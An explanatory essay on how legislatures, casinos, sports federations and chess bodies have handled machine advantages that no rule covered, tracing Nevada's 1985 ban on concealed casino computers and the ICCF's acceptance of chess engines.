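# How Rule-Makers Have Responded to New Machine Advantages Before Banning Them

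## What is a machine advantage that no rule covers?

A machine advantage is an edge over other participants in a contest or market that comes from a device or program rather than from the person using it. A roulette player with a concealed computer has one, and so does a swimmer whose suit creates less drag than other swimmers' suits. The people who wrote the rules often didn't have such a device in mind, so the rule-maker has to decide what to do about conduct its rules don't cover. A rule-maker here is any body that can set binding rules for the contest, such as a legislature, regulator, sports federation or exchange.

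Four cases show how this happens. In 1961, players began carrying hidden computers into casinos to forecast where a roulette ball would land, and Nevada outlawed such devices in 1985. Edward Thorp, who helped build the first one, recounts this history in *The Invention of the First Wearable Computer* (1998). In correspondence chess, which the International Correspondence Chess Federation (2020) defines as chess between players who do not sit opposite each other, competitors began using engines, programs that evaluate positions and propose moves, and the federation came to accept them. In electronic trading, firms paid to cut their latency, the time they need to receive market data and act on it, and some exchanges responded with speed bumps, short delays on incoming orders that reduce the fastest firms' gains. In sport, manufacturers introduced faster suits, shoes and rackets, and federations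 banned some and allowed others.

These cases differ, but they can be compared because each had a rule-maker, a contest with a purpose, and an advantage that a machine supplied. The purpose matters because it gives people grounds to complain. A race exists to compare athletes, so an advantage that doesn't come from the athlete looks illegitimate even when it is legal. Some contests lack a dedicated rule-maker. The America's Cup, a yachting competition, had many rules but no dedicated governing body to apply them, and disputes over hull design followed. That example comes from *The controversy of sports technology* (Dyer, 2015), a review of 31 disputes over sports equipment. Dyer found an argument about fairness in every one, but he looked only for technologies that somebody had contested, so the review cannot show how many new devices passed without complaint.

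The closest published term is "technological doping". Alexe, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Technological Doping in Sport*, apply it to technology that lifts performance beyond the athlete's physiological capacity and also raises concerns about fairness, health or regulatory legitimacy. The definition of "machine advantage" leaves out those concerns because rule-makers still have to decide whether an advantage is objectionable. A machine advantage also depends on what competitors have, and it can fade. When speed skaters began to race on clap skates, whose hinged blade stays on the ice a fraction longer, not everyone could get a pair, and the US federation tried to ban them in the 1997–98 season. Eventually every skater had access to them, so owning a pair was no longer an advantage, though the change in technique had helped some skaters and hurt others.

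### Breach, arguable case and gap

A new device can break an existing rule, arguably fall under one, or be covered by none.

The simplest case is a breach, where using a machine breaks an existing rule. Under the *Rules of Play* of the Correspondence Chess League of America (CCLA), players in "Traditional" games may consult books and databases of past games but may not use an engine to help choose a move. In "Advanced" games, they may. Whether using a program counts as cheating therefore depends on both the program and the event's rules.

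A standard example of an arguable case in legal philosophy is a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. In a 1957 lecture, the Oxford philosopher H. L. A. Hart observed that the rule plainly excludes a car, but that roller skates and toy cars are open to debate. He argued that a general word has a core of settled meaning and a penumbra of doubtful cases. Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, replied that doubt can arise in the core too. In his example, local patriots want to mount a working army truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but it is far from clear that the rule forbids it. Fuller concluded that people apply a rule by asking what it is for. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, summarizes Fuller as holding that a rule's language alone could never determine an outcome.

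When it is arguable whether an existing rule covers a new advantage, someone with authority can settle the question without writing a new rule. When full-length swimsuits appeared before the 2000 Sydney Olympics, the Australian Olympic Committee asked the Court of Arbitration for Sport whether they were legal, and the suits stayed in use. Running shoes have come close to raising the same question. Dyer (2020), in *A Pragmatic Approach to Resolving Technological Unfairness*, judged that Nike's Vaporfly and Alphafly pushed acceptability to the limits of the regulations at the time.

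In a gap there is no such rule to interpret. Crootof and Ard (2021), in *Structuring Techlaw*, give the example of guns made at home on a 3D printer. US federal gun control works by regulating sale and transfer, and the licensing requirement in the 1968 Gun Control Act does not cover people who make a firearm for their own use. Such gaps are rarer than the common complaint that law lags behind technology suggests. Crootof and Ard argue that most existing law applies to most new technology most of the time. For example, the inventor of a new gadget must still obey commercial law when selling it and is still liable for hitting someone with it. A gap therefore means only that no rule addresses the advantage itself, and many rules still apply to the person who has it.

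People can disagree about whether a case is arguable under existing rules or falls in a gap between them. Crootof and Ard borrow a classroom example in which one body of law governs houses, another governs boats, and somebody invents the houseboat. One lawyer will find that both sets of rules apply, and another will find a new thing that neither set fits. The first view supports clarifying old law and the second supports making new law, though a person who wants to escape regulation may also prefer to speak of a gap. A rough test for past cases is what happened when an official tried to use an old rule. If the attempt succeeded, the case was at least arguable, while repeated failure suggests a gap. If no official tried, the evidence is weaker, because officials cannot apply a rule to a device they have not heard of.

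### Why rules leave gaps

People write rules about conduct they can imagine. *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of Hart's *The Concept of Law* (1961), explains why by describing two handicaps. The first is ignorance of fact, because no legislator knows every combination of circumstances that the future will bring. This leads to the second, which Hart calls indeterminacy of aim. His example is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule-makers had cars and buses in mind, and they decided that quiet was worth excluding them. They never decided whether quiet was also worth more than a child's pleasure in an electric toy car, because the question had not come up. When the toy car arrives, somebody has to choose, and the choice makes the original aim more definite.

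James Moor wrote in *What Is Computer Ethics?* (1985) that computers create "policy vacuums", situations in which people have new choices and no policy to guide them, and that a conceptual vacuum often comes with them. Correspondence chess fits this account closely. Before any program played well, players had to find the strongest move by thought and study, so nobody needed to say whether the game was a search for the best moves or a test of the person looking for them. Engines let players find strong moves without being tested. A federation therefore needs some view of what correspondence chess is before it can sensibly rule on engines.

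Better drafting can reduce only some of the uncertainty in a rule. Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty that are both called "open texture". Hart's kind is ordinary vagueness, which a careful drafter can reduce by stating, for example, whether a ban on vehicles in a park covers bicycles. No drafter can remove the philosopher Friedrich Waismann's kind in advance, because something can always appear that does not fit even a carefully written sentence. Bennett Moses imagines a noisy, dirty hover car that flies above the park, which defeats the purpose of the rule but may still escape its words. One of her real examples is the US federal rules on civil evidence-gathering, which were written in the 1930s and listed documents, books, photographs and other tangible things. The rule-makers added computer data in 1970.

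A rule may also be missing because nobody needed it. Crootof and Ard point out that if ordinary people cannot make guns in quantity, a legislature has no reason to regulate the attempt, because cost and difficulty already stop them. Similarly, casinos had no need to ban computers from the roulette table when a computer filled a room, but the one Thorp took to Las Vegas was the size of a cigarette pack. On this view, a gap does not show negligence, because leaving out the rule was reasonable until the technology became practical.

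Legislators who try to look ahead can picture the wrong machine. When the US Congress passed the Digital Millennium Copyright Act in 1998, it expected pirates to sell "black box" hardware for breaking copy protection. Hackers put decryption code on the internet instead, and the first court to apply the ban had to consider whether publishing code was protected speech. According to Crootof and Ard, no member of Congress had raised that question. The court upheld the ban, so poor foresight does not always leave a gap in the law. Drafters can also misdescribe a machine that already exists. *Mind The Gap* (2026) argues that this has happened in current laws on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by using software tools. It argues that competent lawyers based their definitions on a system's apparent reasoning and so missed the engineering decisions that determine the risk, such as which tools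 and data an agent can reach.

### Five responses

A rule-maker that takes up the matter can ban the device, limit it, require approval for it, accept it, or redesign the contest. Before it chooses, while no rule mentions the advantage, it may use a stopgap such as excluding the player or bringing a charge under an older offence.

A ban removes the device from the contest. Tennis banned the "spaghetti" racket of the late 1970s, whose double layer of strings put so much spin on the ball that opponents became confused and made mistakes. A limit allows the device but restricts one of its properties. In 1924 players complained that American tennis balls felt lighter in play than European ones, although the rules already specified size, weight and bounce. From 1926 the governing body also regulated compression.

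Requiring approval reverses the default by keeping equipment out until the rule-maker has examined it. Some of golf's governing bodies require manufacturers to submit new designs before anyone plays with them in a match. Dyer expects that a similar policy would reduce controversy in other sports. His review gives some reason for caution, because golf accounts for six of its 31 disputes, more than any other sport, though those six span about a century. A rule-maker can also easily combine approval with a ban. Nevada's current device law, as published by the Nevada Legislature, forbids devices that project the outcome of a game, but exempts those that are part of an approved game or that the state's gaming commission permits.

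Redesigning the contest keeps the device legal but reduces the advantage it gives. The stock exchange IEX delays all orders by 350 millionths of a second, which, by the exchange's account in Fortune (2016), protects slower investors from traders with faster technology. The US market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), approved the exchange in June 2016 despite opposition from its larger rivals. Casinos had an even simpler way to defeat the roulette computer. They could close betting before the ball was launched, because the computer worked only if the player could bet while the ball was in motion. Thorp looked at games around the world and found that casinos rarely did this.

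Rule-makers can accept a machine advantage by choice or give in after resisting it. The organisers of the Tour de France kept out the rear derailleur, which moves a bicycle chain between sprockets, until about 40 years after its invention, when commercial bicycles had already used it for years. Governments can also allow a technology and give a legal remedy to the people it harms, as Bennett Moses describes. Any of these choices can be reversed. Athletics approved fibreglass vaulting poles in 1962, banned them for a time in 1972 and then allowed them again.

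While no rule applies, the device is in effect accepted, and the people who lose by it must organise and press for change. A precautionary rule puts that burden on those who profit. Crootof and Ard stress this effect of the choice between permission and precaution. A longer wait for a rule therefore keeps the burden on the people who lose for longer.

### Measuring the delay

Delay is the time from a stated starting event to a rule in force. Four starting events are common: first use, when somebody first uses the device in the contest; public disclosure, when anyone interested can find out about it; official notice, when the rule-maker is told about it; and first documented harm, when somebody records a loss that the advantage caused. The end date can also vary, because a rule-maker may adopt a rule months or years before it takes effect.

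An invented case shows how much the choice matters. An archer fits her bow with a sight that corrects for wind, uses it at a tournament in January 2000 and tells nobody. A magazine describes the sight in January 2006. In January 2009 a club writes to the archery federation about it, and in January 2011 an inquiry finds that a user won prize money that would have gone to a rival. The federation adopts a ban in January 2012, and it takes effect in January 2013.

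| Starting event | Years until the federation adopts the rule | Years until the rule is in force |
|---|---|---|
| First use (2000) | 12 | 13 |
| Public disclosure (2006) | 6 | 7 |
| Official notice (2009) | 3 | 4 |
| First documented harm (2011) | 1 | 2 |

A critic of the federation could truthfully say it took thirteen years, and its president could truthfully say one, because they would be counting from different dates. Counting from first use gives the whole time the advantage went unchecked, including years when nobody could have acted. Official notice is the fairest start for judging the federation's own pace. Counting from documented harm makes a rule-maker look fastest, and can do so even if it never looked for harm, since an inquiry that starts late finds harm late. None of these dates is necessarily the trigger, the event after which the rule-maker began to write. In the archery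 case, the trigger might be the club's letter, the inquiry, or something else, such as a television broadcast. If the federation had decided to allow the sight, the count would end with the rule that permitted it. If it had never decided, the period would still be open and there would be no delay to report.

In the real case of the casino computers, the length of the delay also depends on the starting date. Thorp and his collaborator, the mathematician Claude Shannon, tried theirs in Las Vegas in the summer of 1961, nearly 24 years before the governor signed Nevada's device law on 30 May 1985. But they kept the machine secret until 1966, about 19 years before the law was signed.

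## How did concealed casino computers stay legal for more than twenty years?

Secrecy protected the roulette computer for only its first five years. In May 1977, casinos at Lake Tahoe, on Nevada's border with California, caught players wearing computers at the blackjack tables, and investigators concluded that using them broke no law. Nevada did not ban them until eight years later.

### The roulette computer of 1961

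Thorp began by observing that a roulette ball circles its track as smoothly and predictably as a planet. Anyone who measures its speed while the casino is still taking bets can estimate where it will stop.

Thorp and Shannon divided the ball's path into stages. The croupier spins the rotor, the central part with the numbered pockets, in one direction and launches the ball in the other along a sloping outer track. The time the ball takes to circle the track once shows how many revolutions it has left before it drops. On a level wheel, the drop should take about the same time on every spin, although metal deflectors knock the ball off course on perhaps half of spins. The rotor slows very gradually, so its position when the ball arrives is easy to predict. Because the ball then bounces among the dividers between the pockets, the best possible forecast is a sector of the wheel.

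The two men practised on a regulation wheel in Shannon's basement. Each press of the timing switch set off a strobe light that made the ball appear to stand still, so they could see how early or late they had pressed. Their typical timing error fell from about 0.03 to 0.01 seconds. They then learned to work switches inside their shoes with their big toes and did almost as well.

The finished computer had twelve transistors. One toe switch started it and the other timed the wheel. After the operator had timed the rotor, the computer played a repeating scale of eight tones through a tiny loudspeaker in the ear. Each tone stood for one octant, or eighth, of the rotor as it passed a fixed mark. When the ball passed the mark, the operator pressed the switch, and the scale shifted and sped up. When the ball came round again, a second press stopped the tones, and the last one indicated the octant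 to bet on, so the prediction arrived at the same instant as the last measurement. If the operator had misjudged how many revolutions the ball had left, the tones carried on and there was no prediction.

They chose octants partly because Shannon had observed that people respond more slowly as the number of possible signals grows. Betting on several neighbouring numbers also greatly reduced risk while only slightly lowering expected profit.

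Thorp put the expected gain at about 44% of the money staked. An American wheel has 38 numbers, so an octant covers about five of them. A winning number pays 35 to 1. A player who puts one chip on each of five numbers stakes five chips and, if one of the numbers comes up, collects 36, counting the winning chip itself. If the chance of a hit is *p*, the expected gain per chip staked is

(36*p* − 5) / 5 = 7.2*p* − 1.

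A gain of 0.44 requires a chance of winning of *p* = 1.44 / 7.2, or 20%. Without a computer the chance is 5/38, about 13.2%, and the player loses 5.3% of the stake on average. The player breaks even at 5/36, about 13.9%, so an improvement of less than one percentage point removes the house edge. The computer improved the chance by almost seven points, though its user would still lose four spins out of five on average.

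Thorp's figures for the accuracy of the predictions fit this result. He estimated that the errors followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of about ten pockets, roughly a quarter of the wheel. The most likely number would then come up about 4% of the time, against 2.6% by chance. Because a winning bet on a single number returns 36 times the stake, the average return would be 36 × 0.04 = 1.44 times the stake, the same 44% gain. He calculated that the method would still have made money with a standard deviation of up to about 16 pockets.

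The casino test was much less thorough than the laboratory work. In Las Vegas, Shannon stood by the wheel and timed it while writing down numbers, as players with a betting "system" often did, and Thorp placed ten-cent chips from the far end of the table. The hair-thin wires to the earpiece kept breaking, so the pair never bet seriously. Thorp says the predictions matched the laboratory results, but he gives no count of spins, so the evidence for the 44% figure comes mainly from the basement wheel.

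The project lapsed when Thorp left MIT and both men had other work. Nautilus' *Claude Shannon, the Las Vegas Shark*, an excerpt from a 2017 biography by Jimmy Soni and Rob Goodman, gives more weight to fear. The Mafia was deeply involved in Nevada's casinos, and two professors would have struggled to talk their way out of trouble. The excerpt also mentions trouble with the law, but it is hard to say which law they would have broken.

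### Publication and the Eudaemons

Thorp disclosed the computer in the second edition of *Beat the Dealer*, his book on winning at blackjack. Casinos had good reason to read it, because the first edition had taught the public to count cards. Nevada's resort hotels responded by announcing tighter blackjack rules on 1 April 1964, as UC Irvine Libraries' *A Winning Hand* recounts. Gambling machines were not entirely new to Las Vegas either. Banning's *Electronic Brain Upsets Vegas Blackjack Dealers* cites a newspaper report from December 1960 about a small computing machine that advised blackjack players whether to take another card. The legal scholar Schnell-Davis, in *High-Tech Casino Advantage Play* (2012), thinks that casinos probably did not know about the hidden computers that followed. That is plausible for the machines in use, which were few and well concealed, but it is less convincing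 that casinos had not heard of the idea, since Thorp had already published it.

Thorp published the mathematics in 1969, and other inventors built on it. The internet pioneers Larry Roberts and Leonard Kleinrock tried to record the sound of a roulette ball with a hidden microphone but gave up after a casino floor supervisor caught them. In 1972 another group took the first digital roulette computer into a casino.

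The best-documented successors were a group called Eudaemonic Enterprises. One member had telephoned Thorp around 1969, and Thorp had explained the method in detail. Microprocessors later let the group fit a computer into the hollowed-out soles of a pair of leather shoes. They tested their first machines in Las Vegas in 1978 and, like Thorp, reported an expected gain of 44%. Hardware faults kept them from playing on a large scale. By the early 1980s, according to Schnell-Davis, at least one organised team was winning steadily at roulette with computers, but blackjack computers became far more common.

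### Taft's blackjack computers

Blackjack suits a computer because each hand changes the odds of the next. An ace and a card worth ten make a "blackjack", which pays the player one and a half times the bet, while a dealer's blackjack costs the player only the bet. The chance of being dealt one from a full deck is about 4.8%. If the first twelve cards include no aces or ten-valued cards, the chance rises to about 8.2%, because the remaining 40 cards hold all four aces and all sixteen tens. A player who notices can bet more on the next hand. Card counters keep track in their heads with simplified point systems, whereas a computer can record every card and calculate the best play.

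Keith Taft, a self-taught computer engineer from California, took his first wearable blackjack computer to Las Vegas in 1972. He later teamed up with Ken Uston, a former senior vice-president of the Pacific Stock Exchange who had become a professional card counter. Uston recalls in *Casing the Casinos* that he found Taft's design impractical, so the two men reworked it. Their new version, called George, was about the size of an eyeglass case. The player entered each card with four finger switches, which could signal values from 1 to 15. A small vibrating tapper then signaled in dots and dashes how to play the hand and how much to bet, to the nearest ten dollars.

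Uston took the computer George into a small Las Vegas casino on 1 February 1977 and believed this was the first use of a workable blackjack computer in a casino. Taft's tests in 1972 make that doubtful, unless his earlier model doesn't count as "workable". Uston and Taft then split the job between two people. An operator entered the cards and made small bets, while a "Big Player" made large bets, following instructions that the computer sent by radio to a tapper in his shoe. The Big Player looked to pit bosses like a rich, reckless customer, and several casinos gave the team's players free rooms and meals.

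The team grew to eight operators and eight Big Players. By Uston's account, they won more than $20,000 on their first night and were $110,000 ahead after five weeks. Over three of those weeks they won about 80% of the time, compared with the 60% he was used to when counting cards unaided. These are Uston's own figures, and luck matters a great deal over five weeks, but they show what a small team could take from casinos that did not know how it was winning.

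### Lake Tahoe, May 1977

Las Vegas casinos began to follow the Big Players, so Uston moved the team to Lake Tahoe early in May. It was a poor choice because the smaller casinos there regularly warned each other about suspicious players, while those in Las Vegas competed and rarely shared information. A $1,000 bet also drew more attention at Tahoe. The team won $25,000 on its first day.

The next day, which Uston dates to 14 May and Schnell-Davis to 11 May, guards at Harrah's took one of the operators into a back room and searched him. They found a sealed electronic box strapped to his thigh and wired to a keypad he worked through a hole in his pocket. About an hour later Harvey's, across the street, detained two more players. One was Taft's son Marty, who wore an identical box. The other, a young woman named Roxi, at first seemed to be carrying nothing, but then admitted she had a radio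 receiver in the heel of her shoe. The receiver explained why the players had never visibly signalled to each other, but nobody could say what the boxes did.

The casinos turned the players and the equipment over to the police, who charged the players with bunco steering, which Uston describes as luring an unsuspecting person into an illicit gambling game. He supposed that the police had struggled to find a charge that applied. The charge fit poorly because the game was legal, the casino was running it, and the players had lured nobody into it. Uston posted $6,000 in bail, and the team left town.

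To convict anyone, the authorities needed to know what the boxes were for. The police gave them to the Nevada Gaming Commission, which could hardly open them without destroying them because Taft had sealed the circuits in epoxy. After a month, the commission sent them to the FBI, which took another five months to report that they were computers that worked out blackjack strategy. The FBI did not consider them cheating devices because they did not interfere with the game, and prosecutors dropped all the charges.

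No court had ruled on whether Nevada law allowed the computers, but in practice the FBI's technical opinion had much the same effect as a ruling that it did. In 1979 the Las Vegas lawyer Oscar Goodman said publicly that there was nothing illegal about using one. Uston later called this a loophole that somebody would no doubt close one day.

### Why cheating and fraud did not fit

A predictive device forecasts the result of a gambling game or computes the best bet. Such devices fell outside the older offences because they did not interfere with the game.

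Schnell-Davis describes three main kinds of cheating at gambling: altering how the game selects its outcome, learning something about the outcome that other players cannot know, and changing a bet after the result is known. Thorp and Shannon did none of these. They never touched the wheel, anyone at the table could watch the ball, and they placed their bets while the casino was still accepting them. A blackjack computer similarly works from cards the dealer has already shown.

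Courts had considered this kind of advantage in card-counting cases. In 1983 the Nevada Supreme Court said that a card counter "does not alter any of the basic features of the game" and only applies mental skill to information that every player has. Schnell-Davis reasons that if predicting from open information is legal, letting a machine do it is legal too, because the common law, the rules built up by past court decisions, did not distinguish between the two.

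His conclusion is reasonable but not inevitable. The court mentioned both the open information and the player's mental skill, and a computer user shares only the first with a card counter. A prosecutor could have argued that counting was acceptable because it relied on the player's own skill. The ruling also came six years after Lake Tahoe, so it cannot explain why the charges there collapsed. Still, nobody seems to have found a legal authority for the opposite view. I. Nelson Rose, a specialist in gambling law, looked for one in 1985 and found nothing in Nevada to support the common belief that hidden computers were illegal.

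A fraud charge looked more promising, since players went to great lengths to hide what they were doing. Common-law fraud requires a false representation that the victim relies on and is harmed by, and here the false representation was hard to identify. A player who says nothing about the computer on his leg has concealed something but has not obviously misrepresented the bet, and the casino would have offered the same game to anyone. In 1994, the lawyer Thomas Duffy described how a state might build a fraud case but predicted that it would fail. Schnell-Davis found that prosecutors had not charged device users with fraud.

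### New Jersey acts first

After Lake Tahoe the computers became widely known. *Sports Illustrated* published a long article about Taft, Uston and George in April 1979. That June a public television programme showed Taft using George at another Lake Tahoe casino, in front of a pit boss who said on camera that security was too good for that to happen. Taft's partnership with Uston had ended with the arrests, but the publicity brought Taft other customers, and he arranged to sell blackjack computers to anyone who wanted one. He also built two more generations of the computer. The last, Thor, could follow groups of cards through a shuffle.

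New Jersey had allowed casinos only since the 1970s, yet it was the first US jurisdiction to forbid the devices. In 1983 its Casino Control Commission issued a regulation against using computers and similar devices at table games. The commission could make offenders return their winnings and ban them permanently from the state's casinos, but it could not fine or jail them because it was a regulator, not a legislature.

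New Jersey may have acted early partly because of another of Uston's disputes. In Nevada, casinos could refuse to deal to a player they disliked. Uston sued over this, and *CCR Special 5*, smoliva's history of his career, reports that a federal judge ruled in 1978 that no law protected "better than average blackjack players" from discrimination. In May 1982, however, New Jersey's Supreme Court ruled that under state law only the commission could exclude people for how they played, so a casino could not turn Uston away for counting cards. New Jersey casinos therefore had more need of an official rule against computers than Nevada casinos did. The regulation followed within about a year and a half. No document directly connects the two events, but the difference in the casinos' powers would explain why New Jersey, the newer gambling state, moved first.

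### Nevada's seven weeks

Nevada's casinos had faced concealed computers since 1977. The legislature met in 1979, 1981 and 1983 without outlawing them. Casinos confiscated the computers they found, assuming no player would sue to get one back, and players bought replacements.

Nevada acted quickly once the industry asked for a law. Six senators introduced Senate Bill 467 on 9 May 1985, and Sam McMullen, a spokesman for Harrah's, testified before the Senate Judiciary Committee the next day. Harrah's guards had made the first detention at Lake Tahoe eight years earlier. According to Schnell-Davis, the minutes describe a computer that was strapped to the body and operated with toe switches, and that anyone could buy in California for about $3,000. On 23 May an official of the state's Gaming Control Board said that two casinos in rural Nevada had reported losses of $160,000 and $85,000.

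Those two figures are the main evidence of harm, and they are weak. They came from the casinos that had lost the money, which could hardly tell how much they had lost to computers they never noticed. They also do not measure the problem statewide. But legislators had a concrete loss to act on, and no organised group had an obvious reason to defend the players. The bill passed both houses unanimously. A wire story from the day of the final vote, *Blackjack Devices to Count Cards Barred by Nevada Assembly* (1985), mentions no opposition.

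The governor signed the bill three weeks after its introduction, and it took effect on 1 July. Under the Nevada Legislature's *1985 Statutes of Nevada* (1985), a first offence could bring one to ten years in prison, a fine of up to $10,000, or both. For a repeat offence, the judge could not suspend the prison sentence. The legislature also deleted the words "to cheat or facilitate cheating" from the existing penalties for attempting or conspiring to use a prohibited device. This smaller change fits the FBI's finding, because the state no longer had to call the computer a form of cheating to punish its use.

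The act has no clause putting it into force immediately, though several acts that the governor approved on the same day do. Thorp and Rose both describe it as an emergency measure, which fits the legislature's pace but not the act's legal form. Rose adds that it took effect immediately, which the text does not support. Uston said that he kept playing until midnight on the last legal night.

### Did a book cause the law?

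In the same year, Thomas Bass, a member of the Eudaemons, published *The Eudaemonic Pie*, which told the group's story and explained how cheaply it had built its computers. Rose wrote soon afterwards that he did not think the law's timing was a coincidence. The gambler Ian Andersen later pointed out that the law had closely followed the book, and some writers came to treat the book as the cause.

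Schnell-Davis found good evidence in the bill's history that its drafters were not reacting to Bass's book. As introduced, the bill covered only devices for games "played with cards", so a roulette computer like the one Bass described would have stayed legal. If the book had alarmed the drafters, they would hardly have left out the one game it was about.

The bill was limited to card games when it was introduced, but the Senate removed that limit the next day, so the final law also covered roulette. Somebody must have pointed out the omission. It could have been a reader of Bass's book, so the book may have widened the law, although nothing shows that it did. Blackjack is a better explanation for the bill itself, because Taft's computers were on sale, teams had been using them for years, and the witnesses described a machine for counting cards. The sales also help to explain why the industry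 asked for a law in 1985 and not in 1977. Casinos could learn to recognise Uston's team, but by 1985 any player with $3,000 could become a threat by buying a computer.

In 1987 the Nevada Supreme Court upheld the state's device law in the case of a player who had run his computer's wires through his athletic supporter (*Nevada Ban on Card Cheating Devices Upheld in Ruling on Wired Jockstrap*, Los Angeles Times). Other places were slow to follow, and by 2012, according to Schnell-Davis, 13 US states and territories had device laws, while 26 states with legal gambling had none.

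### The Ritz Club, 2004

Britain had no law against using prediction devices in casinos in March 2004, when Vlad Markov and two companions played roulette at the Ritz Club in London. They reportedly used a mobile phone containing a computer and a laser to track the ball and predict the eighth of the wheel where it would land. In two days they won about £1.2 million, or £1.3 million by another count. The police arrested all three and seized the money and the phone. Scotland Yard then concluded that the phone was not a cheating device, released the players and returned everything.

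The outcome was almost the same as at Lake Tahoe 27 years earlier, but the sum was far larger. The details are somewhat uncertain because Schnell-Davis takes most of them from a popular book about gambling scams. They include the claim that Markov would have preferred Las Vegas but chose London because Nevada had outlawed such devices. If that is true, Nevada's law deterred him from playing there and led him to play somewhere without such a law.

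Parliament rewrote the relevant offence soon afterwards. The Gaming Act 1845 had punished people who won money by "any fraud or unlawful device or ill practice", but despite its broad wording it had not led to a prosecution. Section 42 of the Gambling Act 2005, in force since September 2007, makes it a crime to cheat at gambling whether or not the cheat wins anything. Cheating may consist of deception or interference in connection with the way the gambling is conducted, and the section does not mention computers. In 2017 the UK Supreme Court held that cheating does not require dishonesty. The professional gambler Phil Ivey had persuaded a croupier to turn certain cards around so that he could recognise them later, and the court treated this as fixing the deck. A player who only times a roulette wheel does not fix the game, so a prosecutor would probably have to argue that hiding the computer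 deceives the casino.

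## Why did international correspondence chess accept engines?

Correspondence chess officials cannot search players for a hidden computer, as casino guards could, because the players sit at home, often in different countries. They send each other one move at a time and may think about each move for days. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF), which runs the world championship, gave each player 40 days for every ten moves in its 1997 rules for email games (ICCF, 1997). A player could run an engine for all 40 days without any official seeing it.

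### Why a ban is hard to enforce

Correspondence players have always had outside help, first from printed books and later from databases of past games, so a federation that dislikes engines cannot simply forbid it. It has to separate looking up a move from having a program compute one. This is hard because modern reference works let a player look up a computer's answer without running an engine. Jon Edwards, the American player who won the 32nd world championship, lists some of these works in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023). One service stores the analysis that its users' computers have produced, and another gives a computer evaluation of every opening move. Tablebases hold the computed result of every position with up to seven pieces.

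An official who suspects engine use has little evidence to examine. Under the 1997 rules, players had to keep a record of their moves and dates and send it to the tournament director on request. That record could settle a dispute about time, but it couldn't show whether a person or a program had found a move. The director would have to infer engine use from the quality of the play, which could also be the work of a strong player.

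ICCF would have had to make many such inferences with few people. In the year before its 1997 congress, it rated 25,136 results from 7,396 players, and its officials were volunteers. By 2002, its appeals commission had dealt with more than 100 appeals in about a year and complained that there were too many (ICCF, 2002).

The federation also had reason not to drive players away. Participation in its world and European tournaments had fallen from almost 5,000 to 2,000 over twelve years, while a rival email club had gathered about 5,000 players in four years (ICCF, 1998). The president told the 2004 congress that the federation was competing with dozens of internet chess clubs, some of them free (ICCF, 2004). The federation's reason for accepting engines does not appear in these minutes. The explanation that a ban would have been hard to enforce is inferred from the federation's circumstances,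 but the inference is strong because any ban would have relied on players' honesty or on statistics.

### Tolerance before permission

Delegates from the member federations decide ICCF's rules at a yearly congress. The 1997 congress met four months after IBM's computer Deep Blue had beaten the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match. The minutes of the 1997 and 1998 congresses contain no discussion of engines. The delegates spent their time on email, money and slow tournaments. Neither the playing rules they approved in 1997 nor the email rules that ICCF (1999) published mention computer help.

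In 1998 the delegates worried that postal title tournaments were taking longer and longer. One explanation they recorded was that play had become stronger, so more games reached complicated endgames. Engines may have contributed to that, but nobody at the congress appears to have suggested it.

An existing rule arguably covered engines. ICCF's playing rules adopted the laws of the International Chess Federation (FIDE) "where applicable", and FIDE forbids players at the board to use notes or take advice. The ban on notes clearly did not apply to correspondence players, who had always used them. Whether the ban on advice applied, and whether a program's output counted as advice, was debatable. A tournament director could have settled the point, because directors could decide any matter the rules did not cover.

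The omission did little harm at the time. Edwards recalls that the engines on sale in 1996 were too weak to make much difference, and that year he won a strong tournament with nine more wins than losses.

In the minutes for 1997, 1998, 1999 and 2002, the first relevant wording appears in 2002 and points towards a ban. That year ICCF's president presented a draft code of conduct under which players were expected to choose their moves "without seeking external advice", using their own skill and thought. The draft does not name engines, and "advice" might mean only advice from another person. Its list of offences covers abusive messages, abandoned games, theft and assault, but not outside help. The congress ran out of time and postponed adopting the code, although the draft text printed with the minutes says it was adopted. ICCF (2004) approved a code of conduct in Mumbai two years later, but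 that does not establish that the wording about external advice was kept.

The ICCF therefore tolerated engines before making any decision recorded in these minutes. In the late 1990s no rule specifically prohibited engines, and the federation had not decided whether their use was a good thing. It is less clear when tolerance became permission. A congress in another year may have settled the matter, but by 2023 Edwards described engine use as "fully legal" under ICCF's rules.

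Over three revisions, ICCF made its permission for computer use explicit in the section of its rules on tournament organisation. From 2020, it required any event with players from several member federations to follow all its rules, with a few exceptions (ICCF, 2020). From 2025, it extended the requirement to every event that counts for its ratings and let national federations add only rules that do not contradict its own (ICCF, 2025). The 2025 congress then passed proposal 2025-058, and in the rules valid from 1 January 2026, ICCF added "(including allowing the use of computers)" to the statement that rated events must use all ICCF rules (ICCF, 2026).

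Those six words may not be the first written permission to use engines, and players clearly did not need them to do so. They matter more to organisers. ICCF, which once had no rule on engines, no longer lets national federations forbid them in events that count for ICCF ratings.

### The league that kept a ban

The CCLA, the American league introduced earlier, made the opposite choice for its "Traditional" events. Its games run on ICCF's server, so the same server hosts games under both policies. The CCLA keeps its own rating list.

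A CCLA player who suspects an opponent must complain within seven days of the end of the game and supply evidence. The opponent has 21 days to reply, and a league official decides the case. The accuser must prove a "clear and convincing" violation. The official may also look at the suspect's other games in the same event and compare them with the opponents' play.

The league prefers to test play with a commercial program that measures it in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. Such programs generally average the difference between each move and the engine's best move, so a low figure means play close to the engine's. CCLA treats an average between 30 and 60 as normal for players rated below 2000, roughly the level of a strong club player, and accepts 15 to 30 for games between players above 2000. Officials should rely on more than one game and should not convict on quiet draws or very short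 games alone, since a player can avoid mistakes in them without help.

The older test, which the league still allows, counts how often a player's moves match an engine's. The analyst first removes standard opening moves and forced moves, such as recaptures and moves that avoid checkmate, because anybody would play them. The engine Stockfish then searches each remaining position at least 30 ply deep, or 15 moves by each side, and the analyst compares the player's move with Stockfish's top three.

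| CCLA standard | Rated below 2000 | Rated 2000 or above |
|---|---|---|
| Matches with the engine's first choice | 70% | 75% |
| Matches with its first two choices | 80% | 85% |
| Matches with its first three choices | 90% | 95% |
| First choices in a row | fewer than five | fewer than five |
| Moves outside the first three choices | at least one | at least one |

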